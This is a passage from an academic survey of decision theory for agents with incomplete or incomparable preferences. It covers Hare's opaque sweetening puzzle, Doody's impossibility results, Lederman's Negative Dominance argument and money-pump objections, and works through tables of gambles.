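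Bales and colleagues reply that she must take the dollar in the simpler game because it improves the outcome in every state, but it doesn't do so when there are two boxes. To separate the explanations, they replace the coin with a die, so the single box contains A if the die lands on six and B otherwise. She must still take the dollar. But if the same die decides whether the right box of the pair contains A or B, prospectism permits either box. On the function that gives A a utility of 10 and B a utility of 0, the left box now has an expected utility of about 8.3 and the right box about 2.7.

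They find this a surprising mismatch between the theory and the intuition behind it. A prospectist can answer that, with the uneven odds, the left box has a five-in-six chance of containing A, which gives the agent a reason in its favor that she didn't have with a fair coin.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, argues for the same permissive conclusion from the purpose of decision theory. Her example is a donor who has to deliver cash to the office of either a meals programme for homeless people or an arts programme at a school. The two are on a par. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which and has no way to find out. She then sees a man walking east with a heavy suitcase, whom she could give a lift if she drove that way. Every value function in the set now gives going east a higher expected value, but Schoenfield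 thinks the donor may still go either way.

Her argument relies on a principle she calls Link, which applies to choices in which only value matters. Under Link, you must choose an option if you are rationally certain that it will bring about more value than the other, but you aren't required to choose either in particular if you are rationally certain that neither will bring about more value than the other. Schoenfield argues that we care about expected value because we care about value and often don't know which option will produce more of it. She says a theory that requires the eastward trip has an "expected-value fetish", and compares it to a doctor who recommends spinach over kale when everyone knows that neither is healthier.

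This argument seems most persuasive if value consists only in overall rankings. The donor knows that going east won't produce an overall better outcome. But she also knows that it will spare a traveller a hot walk without lowering her chances of funding either programme. Someone can count this in favour of going east without caring about expected value for its own sake.

### Bader and the role of states

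The philosopher Ralf Bader argues in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that agents should use stochastic dominance even when some outcomes are incomparable. The right box stochastically dominates the left because both have a one-in-two chance of giving at least A and a one-in-two chance of at least B, but only the right box can give A + $1 or B + $1. As Doody reports the argument, it matters how good the outcome could have been as well as how it compares with what the other choice would have produced.

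Under Competitiveness, we instead compare the boxes state by state. Bader questions why that should be the right comparison, and often it isn't. Bales and colleagues themselves describe a fatalist who hears an air-raid siren and reasons that he will either die in the raid or survive it. In both cases he would rather not have spent the time in an uncomfortable shelter, so he ignores the siren. He overlooks that the shelter would make him less likely to die. Comparing options within a state is therefore reliable only when the choice doesn't affect how probable the state is. Bader suggests that equal probability may then justify the comparison, and that being in the same state adds nothing. If so, we may just as well compare A + $1 in one state with A in the other, since both have a probability of one half.

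Defenders of Competitiveness can reply that states matter for a different reason. An agent who knows which outcomes occur together knows something about how her options actually compare that she couldn't learn from a list of chances alone.

### Doody's intermediate view

In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody agrees with Hare about the two boxes, at least for the sake of argument, but holds that prospectism goes wrong elsewhere. He first disputes Schoenfield's claim that traditional expected value theory satisfies Link. In Newcomb's problem, an open box contains a thousand dollars, and a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone. Taking both boxes certainly brings a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed box. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because that choice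 is strong evidence that the million is there. Doody thinks evidential decision theory is probably mistaken, but it is a traditional theory with a single utility function, and it violates Link.

He suggests a weaker principle, Weak Link, under which you may choose an option if you know that no other option is actually more valuable and you have some reason to choose it. This is compatible with Hare's verdict, because the agent has no reason to take the left box. If she took the right box, she could later cite the dollar as her reason.

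Doody then changes the case so that the agent does have something to say. In the version from *Hard Choices Made Harder*, the right box contains an extra $20. The agent can pay $2.50 for the right box, or she can roll a die for free and get the left box if it lands on 1 and the right box otherwise. The table assumes that A is in the right box if the coin landed heads.

| | Heads, die lands on 1 (1/12) | Heads, die lands on 2–6 (5/12) | Tails, die lands on 1 (1/12) | Tails, die lands on 2–6 (5/12) |
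|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A + $17.50 | A + $17.50 | B + $17.50 | B + $17.50 |
| Roll | B | A + $20 | A | B + $20 |

If adding $17.50 doesn't close a gap of this size, rolling never gives her a worse outcome than paying, and five times out of six it gives her a better one. Yet prospectism requires her to pay if she values money in proportion to its amount. Both options give her an even chance of each holiday, but paying adds $17.50 for certain, while rolling adds a five-in-six chance of $20, worth about $16.67 on average. Every utility function in her set therefore gives paying the higher expected utility.

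Doody finds it hard to believe that rolling is irrational. He proposes that an option is permissible if, compared with each alternative, it is worse in no state and better in some. A prospectist could reply that the guaranteed money outweighs this advantage. But rolling gives the same chance of each outcome as taking the left box plus a five-in-six chance of $20, so prospectists must treat these two options alike. Neither can turn out worse than paying, but only rolling can turn out better. Doody concludes that prospectists give such facts no weight in any circumstances, which amounts to denying that they are reasons. Prospectists may well accept this, since they can say that the facts merely redescribe outcomes they have already counted.

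Doody notes that the intermediate view also has an awkward consequence. Suppose the right box contains a few extra dollars, and before choosing, the agent can add to the left box either one dollar or a lottery ticket with a tiny chance of winning a million. She prefers the dollar to the ticket. If she adds the dollar, the left box is never better than the right, so she has no reason to take it and must prefer the right box. If she adds the ticket, the left box is never worse and might be better, so she needn't prefer the right box. Replacing the ticket with the dollar, which she likes more, therefore makes it impermissible to choose the left box. Her preferences are also intransitive. She prefers the right box to the left box with the dollar, and the left box with the dollar to the left box with the ticket, but she doesn't prefer the right box to the left box with the ticket.

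### Two arguments that Francis and Gustafsson reject

Francis and Gustafsson reject the permissive answer. They state the principle behind it as Statewise Maximality, the principle that if it is rationally permissible that, in every state, one gamble's outcome is not preferred to another's, then it is rationally permissible not to prefer the first gamble to the second. They argue that this principle is false if any preferential gaps are permissible.

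The main argument for Statewise Maximality starts from the fact that the agent can be certain she wouldn't prefer the right box if she had full information. Its second premise is that if she may be certain of this, she may lack the preference now. Francis and Gustafsson accept the first premise but argue against the second, for which they find two defences in the literature.

One defence is that we may always defer to our fully informed selves by adopting any attitude we know they would have. Francis and Gustafsson reply with a choice between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and the second gives A on heads and A+ on tails. You know that you won't be indifferent between them once you learn how the coin landed, but you should obviously be indifferent now. Limiting deference to positive attitudes doesn't help, because "either preferring or dispreferring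 the first gamble" seems positive, and you know you will have that attitude later even though you shouldn't have it now.

The rule also can't be to defer to your informed self about whatever would settle the choice. Suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, and each bet wins $1 if right and loses $3 if wrong. You shouldn't bet, even though your informed self would certainly prefer one of the bets to not betting.

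A defender of deference could answer these examples by saying that we may defer when our informed self would have the same attitude in every state, whether that is a preference for the first option, a preference for the second, indifference or a gap. This rule doesn't apply to the example with A+, where the informed self prefers one gamble if the coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails, but it does apply to Hare's boxes, where the informed self has a gap either way. Francis and Gustafsson could fairly ask what makes these four attitudes special. But the restricted rule isn't obviously arbitrary, and refuting it takes a more direct argument.

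The other defence is that decision theory should help us get final outcomes we prefer. The agent knows that taking the right box won't get her an outcome she prefers to the one in the left box, so on this view a theory has no reason to require it. Francis and Gustafsson consider making this precise by counting only the states in which she has a preference and treating the rest as neutral. On that approach, she should prefer a gamble that is never worse than another and is better in some state. This leads to trouble with the following gambles, where A+ is better than A and both are incomparable with B.

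| | State 1 (1/3) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 is better than Gamble 2 in State 1, and she has a gap between their outcomes in the other two states, so she should prefer Gamble 1. By the same reasoning, she should prefer Gamble 2 to Gamble 3 because of State 2, and Gamble 3 to Gamble 1 because of State 3. These preferences form a cycle, even though all three gambles give her the same chances of the same outcomes. Doody uses a case of this kind to reject Strong Competitiveness. The case shows that a gap in some state isn't the same as a tie there, but it doesn't refute Competitiveness, which permits choices without requiring preferences.

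Francis and Gustafsson propose a different reading of the idea that final outcomes come first, on which anything that favours a gamble must come from something that favours its outcomes. Suppose the would-be lawyer from earlier would earn $120,000 in law and $30,000 as a poet. The left box makes her a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails, while the right box does the reverse and adds a dollar to her salary either way. Fulfilment favours the right box on heads and the left box on tails, by the same amount. Money favours the left box by $89,999 on heads and the right box by $90,001 on tails. Fulfilment therefore cancels out, and money favours the right box by a dollar on average.

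On this reading, the final outcomes support taking the right box, although she never gets an outcome she prefers overall. Francis and Gustafsson object that Statewise Maximality involves an "overall-ranking fetish", because it requires her to care about the overall ranking of outcomes, not just about the features she bases that ranking on. They make the same objection to a related principle, Negative Dominance.

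The calculation works because the dollar is worth the same whichever career it comes with, and because money on heads counts as much as money on tails. A deferentialist who lets the importance of money vary from state to state could deny the second point.

### The argument from coin-flip indifference

Their direct argument is meant to show that the agent can't reasonably treat the states so differently. Someone is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if, on a fair coin flip, getting X on heads and Y on tails is exactly as good to her as getting Y on heads and X on tails.

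If she is coin-flip indifferent between A and B, the puzzle has an easy solution. Without the dollar, she is indifferent between the two boxes. Adding the dollar makes the right box better in every state than it was before, so by transitivity she must prefer the right box with the dollar to the left box.

So the argument depends on why she should be coin-flip indifferent between two prizes she can't compare. Francis and Gustafsson first show that coin-flip indifference is transitive. They assume the Sure-Thing Principle, which lets us compare two gambles by ignoring any state in which they have the same outcome. Suppose she is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z, and consider four gambles on three equally likely states.

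| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | X | Z | Y |
| Gamble 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Gamble 3 | Z | Y | X |
| Gamble 4 | Z | X | Y |

Gambles 1 and 2 both give Z in State 2 and differ only by swapping X and Y, so she is indifferent between them. She is likewise indifferent between Gambles 2 and 3, which swap Y and Z, and between Gambles 3 and 4, which swap X and Y again. By transitivity, she is indifferent between Gambles 1 and 4. These both give Y in State 3 and differ only by swapping X and Z. Ignoring State 3, she must therefore be coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.

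The last step uses a third outcome that is worse than both prizes in every respect she cares about. In Francis and Gustafsson's example, the prizes are an apple and an orange, and the third outcome is some poison. They assume that if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect, she is coin-flip indifferent between the two. So she is coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the poison, and between the poison and the orange. She is therefore also coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange, which she can't compare.

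This last assumption looks close to what the argument is meant to prove, as Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge. But it applies only to outcomes that are easy to compare, where nobody had objected to reasoning from chances alone. Rejecting it would also be hard to defend. Suppose one gamble gives her the apple on heads and the poison on tails, and another gives her the poison on heads, the apple on tails and a dollar either way. She should clearly choose the second, but if she needn't be indifferent between the gambles without the dollar, it is hard to see why adding it should settle the choice. She also can't limit the exception to apples and oranges, because if she isn't coin-flip indifferent between those, then by transitivity she isn't coin-flip indifferent between the poison and at least one of them.

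The assumption doesn't bring back a common scale for the fruit, because she needn't be able to compare how much better the apple is than poison with how much better the orange is than poison.

The Sure-Thing Principle is more controversial in general. The economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which many people violate it, and some philosophers think those preferences are rational. Francis and Gustafsson disagree, but their argument may not need a general defence of the principle. All four gambles give the same chances of X, Y and Z, so someone who violates the principle because of her attitude to risk has no obvious reason to distinguish between them.

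The remaining premise, transitivity, is the one a defender of the permissive answer is most likely to reject. Francis and Gustafsson concede that it may be less compelling if gaps are permissible. Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that any plausible theory for agents with gaps will violate transitivity if it says that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse. But the small-improvement argument for gaps relies on transitivity to show that the would-be lawyer isn't simply indifferent between her careers. To keep that argument, the defender would have to accept transitivity for outcomes that are certain, reject it for gambles, and explain why the two differ.

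### Doody's impossibility results

*Hard Choices Made Harder* proves that no theory for agents with gaps in their preferences can satisfy every plausible constraint on choices under uncertainty. Doody begins with four constraints that already conflict in Hare's puzzle.

- Neutrality: if two options give the same chances of the same outcomes, you must be indifferent between them.
- Strict Dominance: if you prefer one option's outcome in every state, you must prefer that option.
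- Sensitivity to Sweetening: if you are indifferent between two options, anything you prefer to one of them you should also prefer to the other.
- Never Worse: if an option's outcome is never worse than another's, you aren't required to prefer the other.

Neutrality requires the agent to be indifferent between the boxes before the host adds the dollar. The other two requirements then require her to prefer the right box, but under Never Worse she needn't prefer it. Doody considers this result of limited interest, because the best reasons for Neutrality are also reasons to reject Never Worse, and vice versa. So he replaces both with constraints he thinks are harder to deny.

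Under Never Worse, Likely Better, which replaces Never Worse, you aren't required to disprefer an option that is never worse than another if it also has more than a 50% chance of being better. Orthogonal Equipoise, which replaces Neutrality, applies only when you have no gap between the two options' outcomes in any state. It requires you to be indifferent if, on every utility function in your set, the average amount by which the first option might be better equals the average amount by which the second might be. For example, if you already own one of the boxes unopened, you can still weigh a dollar against a lottery ticket, because you will have the same holiday either way. The result also assumes Sensitivity to Sweetening, the transitivity of preference and of indifference, and Weak Dominance, which requires you to prefer an option that is at least as good in every state and better in some.

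Doody derives the contradiction by placing two further options between paying and rolling. The agent values money in proportion to its amount, and values the money and the prizes independently.

| | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2–6 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the right box | A + $17.50 | A + $17.50 | B + $17.50 | B + $17.50 |
| Left box and $17 | B + $17 | B + $17 | A + $17 | A + $17 |
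| Left box and a chance of $20.25 | B | B + $20.25 | A | A + $20.25 |
| Roll | B | A + $20 | A | B + $20 |

The constraints require her to prefer each option to the one below it. The first comparison is the hardest, because it is between A and B in every state. Doody avoids comparing them directly by imagining two buttons. If she pushes neither, she gets B on heads and A on tails. Pushing the first button moves A from tails to heads, so she gets both prizes on heads and nothing on tails. She gains A in one state and loses it in an equally likely one, so by Orthogonal Equipoise she is indifferent. Pushing the second button moves B from heads to tails, and she is indifferent about that too. With both buttons pushed, she gets A on heads and B on tails. By transitivity, she is indifferent between pushing neither button and pushing both, although no step compared A with B. The extra 50 cents then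 makes her prefer paying over the left box with $17.

The second comparison concerns only money. A five-in-six chance of $20.25 is worth $16.875, which is less than $17. For the third, she can use the same method to exchange the prizes in the states where the die lands on 2–6, and the left box is then 25 cents better in those states. By transitivity, she must prefer paying to rolling. But rolling is never worse than paying and is probably better, so by Never Worse, Likely Better, she isn't required to prefer paying.

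| Theory | Gives up in the first result | Gives up in the second result |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectism | Never Worse | Never Worse, Likely Better |
| Deferentialism and Competitiveness | Neutrality | Transitivity, on Doody's recommendation |
| Doody's intermediate view | Never Worse | Transitivity |

Stochastic dominance doesn't settle the second case by itself. Paying doesn't dominate rolling, since only rolling has a chance of A + $20. Someone who accepts stochastic dominance could therefore permit rolling, but she would have to reject one of the other constraints. Bader, Francis and Gustafsson all defend something weaker than prospectism, and a reader could accept their verdict on the dollar without accepting that the agent must pay $2.50.

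Orthogonal Equipoise may also be more contentious than Doody suggests. It assumes that A is worth as much on heads as on tails, although it never compares A with B. Someone who assesses each state with a different utility function could reject this assumption, just as she could refuse to be coin-flip indifferent between an apple and poison. She would then face the same difficulty about the dollar.

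Doody thinks the two most promising responses are to deny Never Worse, Likely Better and to deny transitivity, and he doesn't choose between them. He also resists the suggestion that an agent with gaps should resolve them before using decision theory, because he doubts that people can always do this, or that they should.

Rabinowicz (2021) sides with the defenders of Neutrality in *Incommensurability Meets Risk*. Doody reports that he argues for a very similar principle, which he calls Permutation, and Francis and Gustafsson credit him with the same objection to deferring about "not indifferent". His account of parity, which defines "better" by what rationality requires us to prefer, also seems to imply that the right box is better. Suppose that all permissible sets of preferences are complete and follow expected utility. Some reasonable people then prefer skiing and others prefer the beach,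 but all of them prefer the right box, so it is better. They would also all rather pay $2.50 than roll the die, so paying is better, even though it can't give the agent an outcome she prefers and will probably give her a worse one.

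## Whether a gamble can beat an outcome that none of its results beats

The disputes about Hare's boxes and Doody's die depend on which outcomes occur in the same state, but the philosopher Harvey Lederman has found a puzzle that doesn't. It concerns a principle he calls Negative Dominance, under which an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

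Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, points out that every plausible theory for complete preferences already satisfies this principle. If an agent with complete preferences prefers no outcome of gamble G to any outcome of gamble H, then she finds every outcome of H at least as good as every outcome of G, so she has no reason to prefer G. This reasoning fails at the first step for an agent with gaps in her preferences, because someone who doesn't prefer law to poetry needn't find poetry at least as good as law.

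Our would-be lawyer with two utility functions violates the principle. One function gives law 6.0 and poetry 5.0, and the other reverses those scores, so a coin flip between the two careers averages 5.5 on both functions. Suppose she could also become a librarian, which scores 5.4 on both. She prefers neither law nor poetry to the library job, because each scores 5.0 on one of the functions. But she prefers the coin flip to the library job, because it scores higher on both.

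### Why the preference looks strange

She will end up with one career, not an average of two. If she doesn't enjoy gambling for its own sake, she should prefer the flip only if she prefers one of its possible results to the alternative, and she doesn't.

Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, adds an argument that compares two offers. Suppose someone offers her a choice of all three careers, and she can't settle on one. The offer is then withdrawn, and she must choose between the library job and a coin flip between law and poetry. According to her utility functions, this second choice is easy. Lederman finds that bizarre, since nothing in the first choice favoured either law or poetry over the library.

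A defender of the flip can reply that the library job was never a reasonable choice. When all three careers are available, the stricter rule that Seidenfeld and colleagues study excludes it, because no function in her set ranks it first. But she may choose the library job when the only alternative is law, and also when the only alternative is poetry. Lederman thinks it implausible that she may not choose it when both are available.

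He also suggests that averaging goes wrong because it ignores which scores occur together. A flip between a career that scores 8 on both pay and fulfilment and one that scores 3 on both has the same averages as the flip between law and poetry. But the first flip might give her a career that is plainly better than the library job, while the second can give her high pay only with low fulfilment.

Negative Dominance is compatible with either answer to Hare's puzzle. Even someone who thinks the agent must take the right box can accept it, because the principle allows her to prefer that box: it might contain A + $1, which she prefers to the A that might be in the left box.

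### Lederman's proof

The conflict doesn't depend on using a set of utility functions. Lederman's example is Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for quite different reasons. She would trade a matchstick for a hundred marbles. But she has a gap between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, and another between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. She values each extra marble as much as the last, and the same is true of matchsticks. She neither seeks nor avoids risk.

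The proof uses Independence and Unidimensional Expectations, the principle that Mira is indifferent between a gamble and its average result if the gamble's results differ only in matchsticks or only in marbles. Lederman regards this principle as nearly a definition of valuing marbles and matchsticks as Mira does. The table lists each result as a change in matchsticks followed by a change in marbles.

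| Gamble | Four equally likely results | Mira's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | Indifferent between this and what she has |
| Second | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | Prefers this to the first |
| Third | (4, −2), (−2, 4), (−2, 4), (4, −2) | Indifferent between this and the second |

The first gamble combines two coin flips, one for four matchsticks and one for four marbles. Each flip averages zero, so Mira is indifferent between playing it and keeping what she has. By Independence, she is also indifferent between keeping what she has and an even chance of playing one flip or the other.

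The second gamble adds four marbles to the result in which she loses four matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the result in which she loses four marbles. Both changes are improvements, so she prefers the second gamble to what she has.

To reach the third gamble, we regroup the results. She gains four marbles in both (−4, 4) and (0, 4), and only the matchsticks differ, so an even chance of the two is exactly as good to her as (−2, 4). Likewise, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is exactly as good as (4, −2). By Independence, we can replace each pair with its average, which leaves a coin flip between (−2, 4) and (4, −2). By transitivity, she must prefer this flip to what she has, although she prefers neither of its results. So Independence, Unidimensional Expectations and Negative Dominance can't all hold.

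Lederman shows that weaker assumptions are enough. Mira could value each additional marble less than the one before, or be cautious about risk, as long as gambles on marbles alone or matchsticks alone still have exact equivalents. But the proof does need a certain pattern of gaps. The outcome (1, 1), which Mira plainly prefers to what she has, lies midway between two outcomes that she can't compare with what she has. To rule out this pattern, we would have to say that someone can be torn about giving up marbles for matchsticks but never about giving up matchsticks for marbles. The usual reasons for believing in gaps don't support this asymmetry.

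Unidimensional Expectations is also a problem for Competitiveness, the principle that permits choosing either of Hare's boxes. Suppose Mira can play one of two games, each decided by the same coin flip. In the first, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four matchsticks on tails. In the second, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four marbles on tails. The first game averages zero and the second averages a gain of one marble, so she should prefer the second. But compared with the first game, the second leaves her with four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles on heads, and four more marbles and four fewer matchsticks on tails. If she doesn't prefer the second game's result in either case, Competitiveness permits her to choose the first game. Deferentialism is even more permissive. According to Lederman, it lets her refuse a coin flip that would either win her a hundred matchsticks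 or lose her one.

### Keeping Negative Dominance and giving up Independence

Lederman builds a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and adds two other principles. Under one of them, Good Expectations, an agent who can rank all the possible results of a gamble against one another is indifferent between the gamble and its average. Mira is therefore indifferent between gaining one of each item and a coin flip in which she either gains four of each or loses two of each. The flip between (−2, 4) and (4, −2) has the same average, but she can't rank its results, so the principle doesn't apply.

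The other principle is a version of stochastic dominance adapted to incomparable outcomes, for which the usual definition can go wrong. Suppose one gamble gives a 68% chance of (2, 2) and otherwise (0, 0), while a second gives a one-in-three chance each of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The first dominates the second by the usual definition, although it has a 32% chance of a result worse than anything the second could produce. The philosopher Jeffrey Russell's corrected version divides the two gambles into matching slices of probability. One gamble dominates the other if its result is at least as preferred in every slice and preferred in some.

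Lederman proves that the three principles are consistent. When an agent can rank all the results of a gamble, the gamble's average lies between the worst and the best. So if one such gamble has a better average than another, its best result is better than the other's worst, as Negative Dominance requires. The proof assumes an agent who never trades one dimension off against another, but it also applies to our would-be lawyer if we treat her scores on the two utility functions as the dimensions.

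The theory blocks the proof about Mira in two places. She is indifferent between what she has and each half of the first gamble, but not between what she has and the whole gamble. She also isn't indifferent between the second and third gambles. One of these failures would be enough to avoid the contradiction, but nobody knows whether a theory with the same principles could avoid the first failure.

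Many philosophers reject Independence because of Allais's examples, but their reasons don't explain why the theory requires Mira to violate it. They usually say that caution about risk is permissible, not required, and Mira isn't cautious. Lederman has no explanation for the requirement either and isn't convinced that the theory is right.

We can keep both Independence and Negative Dominance by using a set that contains very uneven utility functions. One function might give 1 to every career that at least matches the library job on both pay and fulfilment, and 0 to the rest. Law and poetry both get 0, so the coin flip does too, and our would-be lawyer no longer prefers it to the library job. But if her set contains a similar function for every possible career, she can't rank most gambles that differ only in pay. With fulfilment held fixed, for example, she couldn't rank a certain pay score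 of 5 against an even chance of 4.9 or 10.

### An argument against incomparability itself

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) uses gambles that affect several people to argue that the real mistake is to allow incomparable outcomes. The 2025 revision is titled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. The paper's examples are an artist and a banker, but a lawyer and a poet work equally well. Suppose a life in law and a life in poetry are incomparable for both Ana and Ben, and a coin flip will decide their careers.

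| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Ana is a lawyer, Ben is a poet | Ana is a poet, Ben is a lawyer |
| Gamble 2 | Both are lawyers and earn $1,000 more | Both are poets |

Both gambles give each person an even chance of law and poetry, but in Gamble 2 law comes with a raise. The argument's second main principle, Personal Good, therefore implies Gamble 2 is better overall. It applies only when each person's chance of existing is the same in both gambles. One gamble is then better if it gives someone a stochastically dominant prospect and everyone else a prospect at least as good by the same test.

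"Both are poets" differs from either result of Gamble 1 only in that one person is a poet instead of a lawyer. A poet's life and a lawyer's life are incomparable, so the outcomes seem incomparable too. The same is true of "both are lawyers", and a small raise doesn't change that. No result of Gamble 2 is better than any result of Gamble 1, so by Negative Dominance Gamble 2 isn't better than Gamble 1.

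This argument needs neither Independence nor averages, but it relies on three auxiliary assumptions.

- Richness: the outcomes and gambles in the example are among those that we can assess.
- Incomparability Transmission: if two outcomes differ only in which of two incomparable lives one person has, the outcomes are incomparable.
- Small Improvements: if an outcome is incomparable with two others, we can make it slightly better or slightly worse for someone while it remains incomparable with both.

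Someone who values equality might challenge Incomparability Transmission by saying that two lawyers are better than a lawyer and a poet. Tarsney and colleagues reply that we could then put the raise in Gamble 1. Personal Good would imply that Gamble 1 is better, although its less equal results are no better than those of Gamble 2.

The argument also works if we replace poetry with never existing. It therefore threatens theories on which adding a person can make an outcome incomparable with the original. A version with groups in place of Ana and Ben covers conflicts between values such as total welfare and equality.

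The argument doesn't cover some forms of incompleteness. The version with groups assumes that exchanging one distribution of lives for another makes outcomes incomparable whatever happens to everyone else, so it leaves out incomparability that depends on the rest of the population. But Tarsney and colleagues can't think of a plausible theory that avoids every case they need. The argument also doesn't apply to gaps in a person's preferences, because it concerns only what is better. Gambles might also be incomparable even if outcomes never are, for example because several attitudes to risk are reasonable. Tarsney and colleagues extend their argument to gambles, but only those with finitely many possible outcomes. The extension needs further assumptions, including that any sufficiently large group of possible people could realise any level of overall value.

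Personal Good and Negative Dominance also conflict in an infinite case where all lives are comparable. Groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on people are created in order, with a one-in-three chance of stopping after each group. In the first gamble, the last group has bad lives, worth −1 each, and all earlier groups have good lives, worth 1 each. In the second, the values are reversed. Anyone who exists has a two-in-three chance of a good life in the first gamble and a one-in-three chance in the second, so Personal Good implies that the first is better. But the last group always has one more member than all the earlier groups combined, so total welfare is certain to be −1 in the first gamble and 1 in the second. If outcomes with more total welfare are better, Negative Dominance implies that the first gamble isn't better.

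At least one of the two principles must therefore have exceptions, whether or not any outcomes are incomparable. This weakens the argument against incomparability, because a principle that fails in infinite cases might also fail in the case of Ana and Ben.

### The reply from pay and vacation

Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural response for believers in incomparability is to reject Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson offer a reason to do so. In their example, you have a job offer and can choose a plain package or a mystery package, which is a fair coin flip between two other packages.

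| Package | Salary | Vacation days |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $160,000 | 35 |
| Mystery, heads | $100,000 | 55 |
| Mystery, tails | $200,000 | 5 |
| Average of the mystery package | $150,000 | 30 |

If you value every extra dollar the same and every extra day the same, you would presumably prefer the plain package, which gives you $10,000 and five days more than the mystery package on average. You might still have no preference between the plain package and either package the mystery one could turn out to be, in which case your preferences violate Negative Dominance.

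Francis and Gustafsson therefore say the principle involves the same "overall-ranking fetish" as Statewise Maximality, since following it would require you to care about more than pay and vacation. Their answer also addresses Lederman's worry that a preference for a gamble would be inexplicable without a preference for one of its prizes. Our would-be lawyer can prefer the coin flip to the library job because of the pay and fulfilment the flip offers, without preferring either of its possible careers to the library job overall.

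A defender of Negative Dominance can object to assessing pay and vacation separately. If you value each linearly, we know how you rank gambles in which only one of them varies, but the mystery package varies both. Lederman makes a related point about Personal Good. Asking what a gamble offers each person is appealing because people have interests, but pay and vacation have no interests of their own. The reply is that you have an interest in both. Francis and Gustafsson also need to claim only that you may prefer the plain package, a preference that would be irrational under Negative Dominance.

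They add an example in which one consideration favours the gamble whatever happens. On a view that Gustafsson developed, a higher quality of life makes an outcome better, but a large enough difference in population size makes two outcomes incomparable. Suppose one outcome has 10 billion people, and a gamble gives an even chance of 8 billion or 12 billion people, with better lives in either case. Each result may be incomparable with the sure outcome because their population sizes differ too much. But the gamble has the same average population and guarantees better lives, so it is easy to say what makes it better, even if neither of its results is better.

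### What each way out costs

Denying that outcomes can be incomparable removes the conflict, but it means letting principles about gambles settle which lives are better. Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem backwards. Lederman draws an analogy with stacks of dollar bills and casino bets. It may be hard to say which of two bets is worth more, or there may be no answer, but that casts no doubt on which of two stacks is worth more. Similarly, if goodness behaves oddly for gambles, this may be only weak evidence about outcomes. He concludes that the puzzle should make us somewhat, but not much, more confident in completeness.

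Anyone who accepts that some outcomes are incomparable must give up Independence, Negative Dominance, or ordinary ways of ranking gambles on a single dimension. Giving up Negative Dominance seems easier to defend than giving up Independence. Nobody has explained why an agent with no special attitude to risk should violate Independence, but Francis and Gustafsson can explain why someone might prefer a gamble to an outcome that none of its results beats.

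A weaker principle, which Tarsney and colleagues call Supervaluational Negative Dominance, also keeps some of the appeal of Negative Dominance. Under this principle, one gamble is better than another only if, on every admissible way of filling the gaps, some result of the first is better than some result of the second. The would-be lawyer's preference for the coin flip passes this test, because law beats the library job on the pay-heavy function and poetry beats it on the fulfilment-heavy one. Anyone who ranks gambles with a set of utility functions will satisfy the principle, since an average can't be higher than every value that goes into it.

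This replacement suits Broome's view of incomparability as vagueness especially well. On his view, it can be definitely true that law or poetry is better than the library job, but indefinite which of them is better. Someone who thinks that both careers are definitely not better than the library job can't explain the preference this way and has to rely on something like Francis and Gustafsson's appeal to pay and fulfilment.

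Rejecting Negative Dominance also affects Hare's puzzle. Schoenfield, and Bales and colleagues, permit taking either box because neither can turn out worse than the other. Their principles also permit the would-be lawyer to take the library job over the coin flip, since neither law nor poetry is better than the library job. Anyone who says she must take the flip has to reject those principles and needs another reason to permit taking either box.

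## Whether incomplete preferences lead to losses over a series of choices

Our would-be lawyer has an offer from a law firm at $121,000 a year (L+). Someone offers her the poetry career (P) in exchange. She has no preference between the two, so she agrees. She can then exchange poetry for the law career at $120,000 (L). She has no preference between those either, so she agrees again. She ends up with L when she could have kept L+, which she prefers.

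If she would also pay a little to trade L back for L+, the trades can start again, and she loses more each round. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Bales and colleagues describe one in which the agent pays ten cents a round, but they set the problem aside.

The loss depends on her preferences being incomplete. If she were exactly indifferent between L+ and poetry, she would prefer poetry to L and refuse the second trade. The loss also depends on our assumptions that she may take any option she doesn't rank below another one on offer, ignores what she has already turned down, and judges each offer without planning for the next.

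### Being free to lose and being forced to

Martin Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, uses trades like these against Hare's prospectism, which permits any option that comes out best on at least one way of filling the gaps in the agent's preferences. Prospectism permits the first trade because one way of filling them ranks poetry above L+, and the second because another ranks L above poetry. No single way permits both trades, since all of them rank L+ above L, but prospectism doesn't require her to use the same one for both. Peterson concludes that we should reject any theory that permits choices the agent knows in advance will lead to a sure loss.

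Still, she could refuse either trade without going against a preference. Agents with cyclic preferences are worse off. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes an academic who prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000, because it pays a lot more. The academic also prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, because each offers more prestige for slightly less money. A dean who charges $20 for each exchange can take $60 and leave the academic with the original contract.

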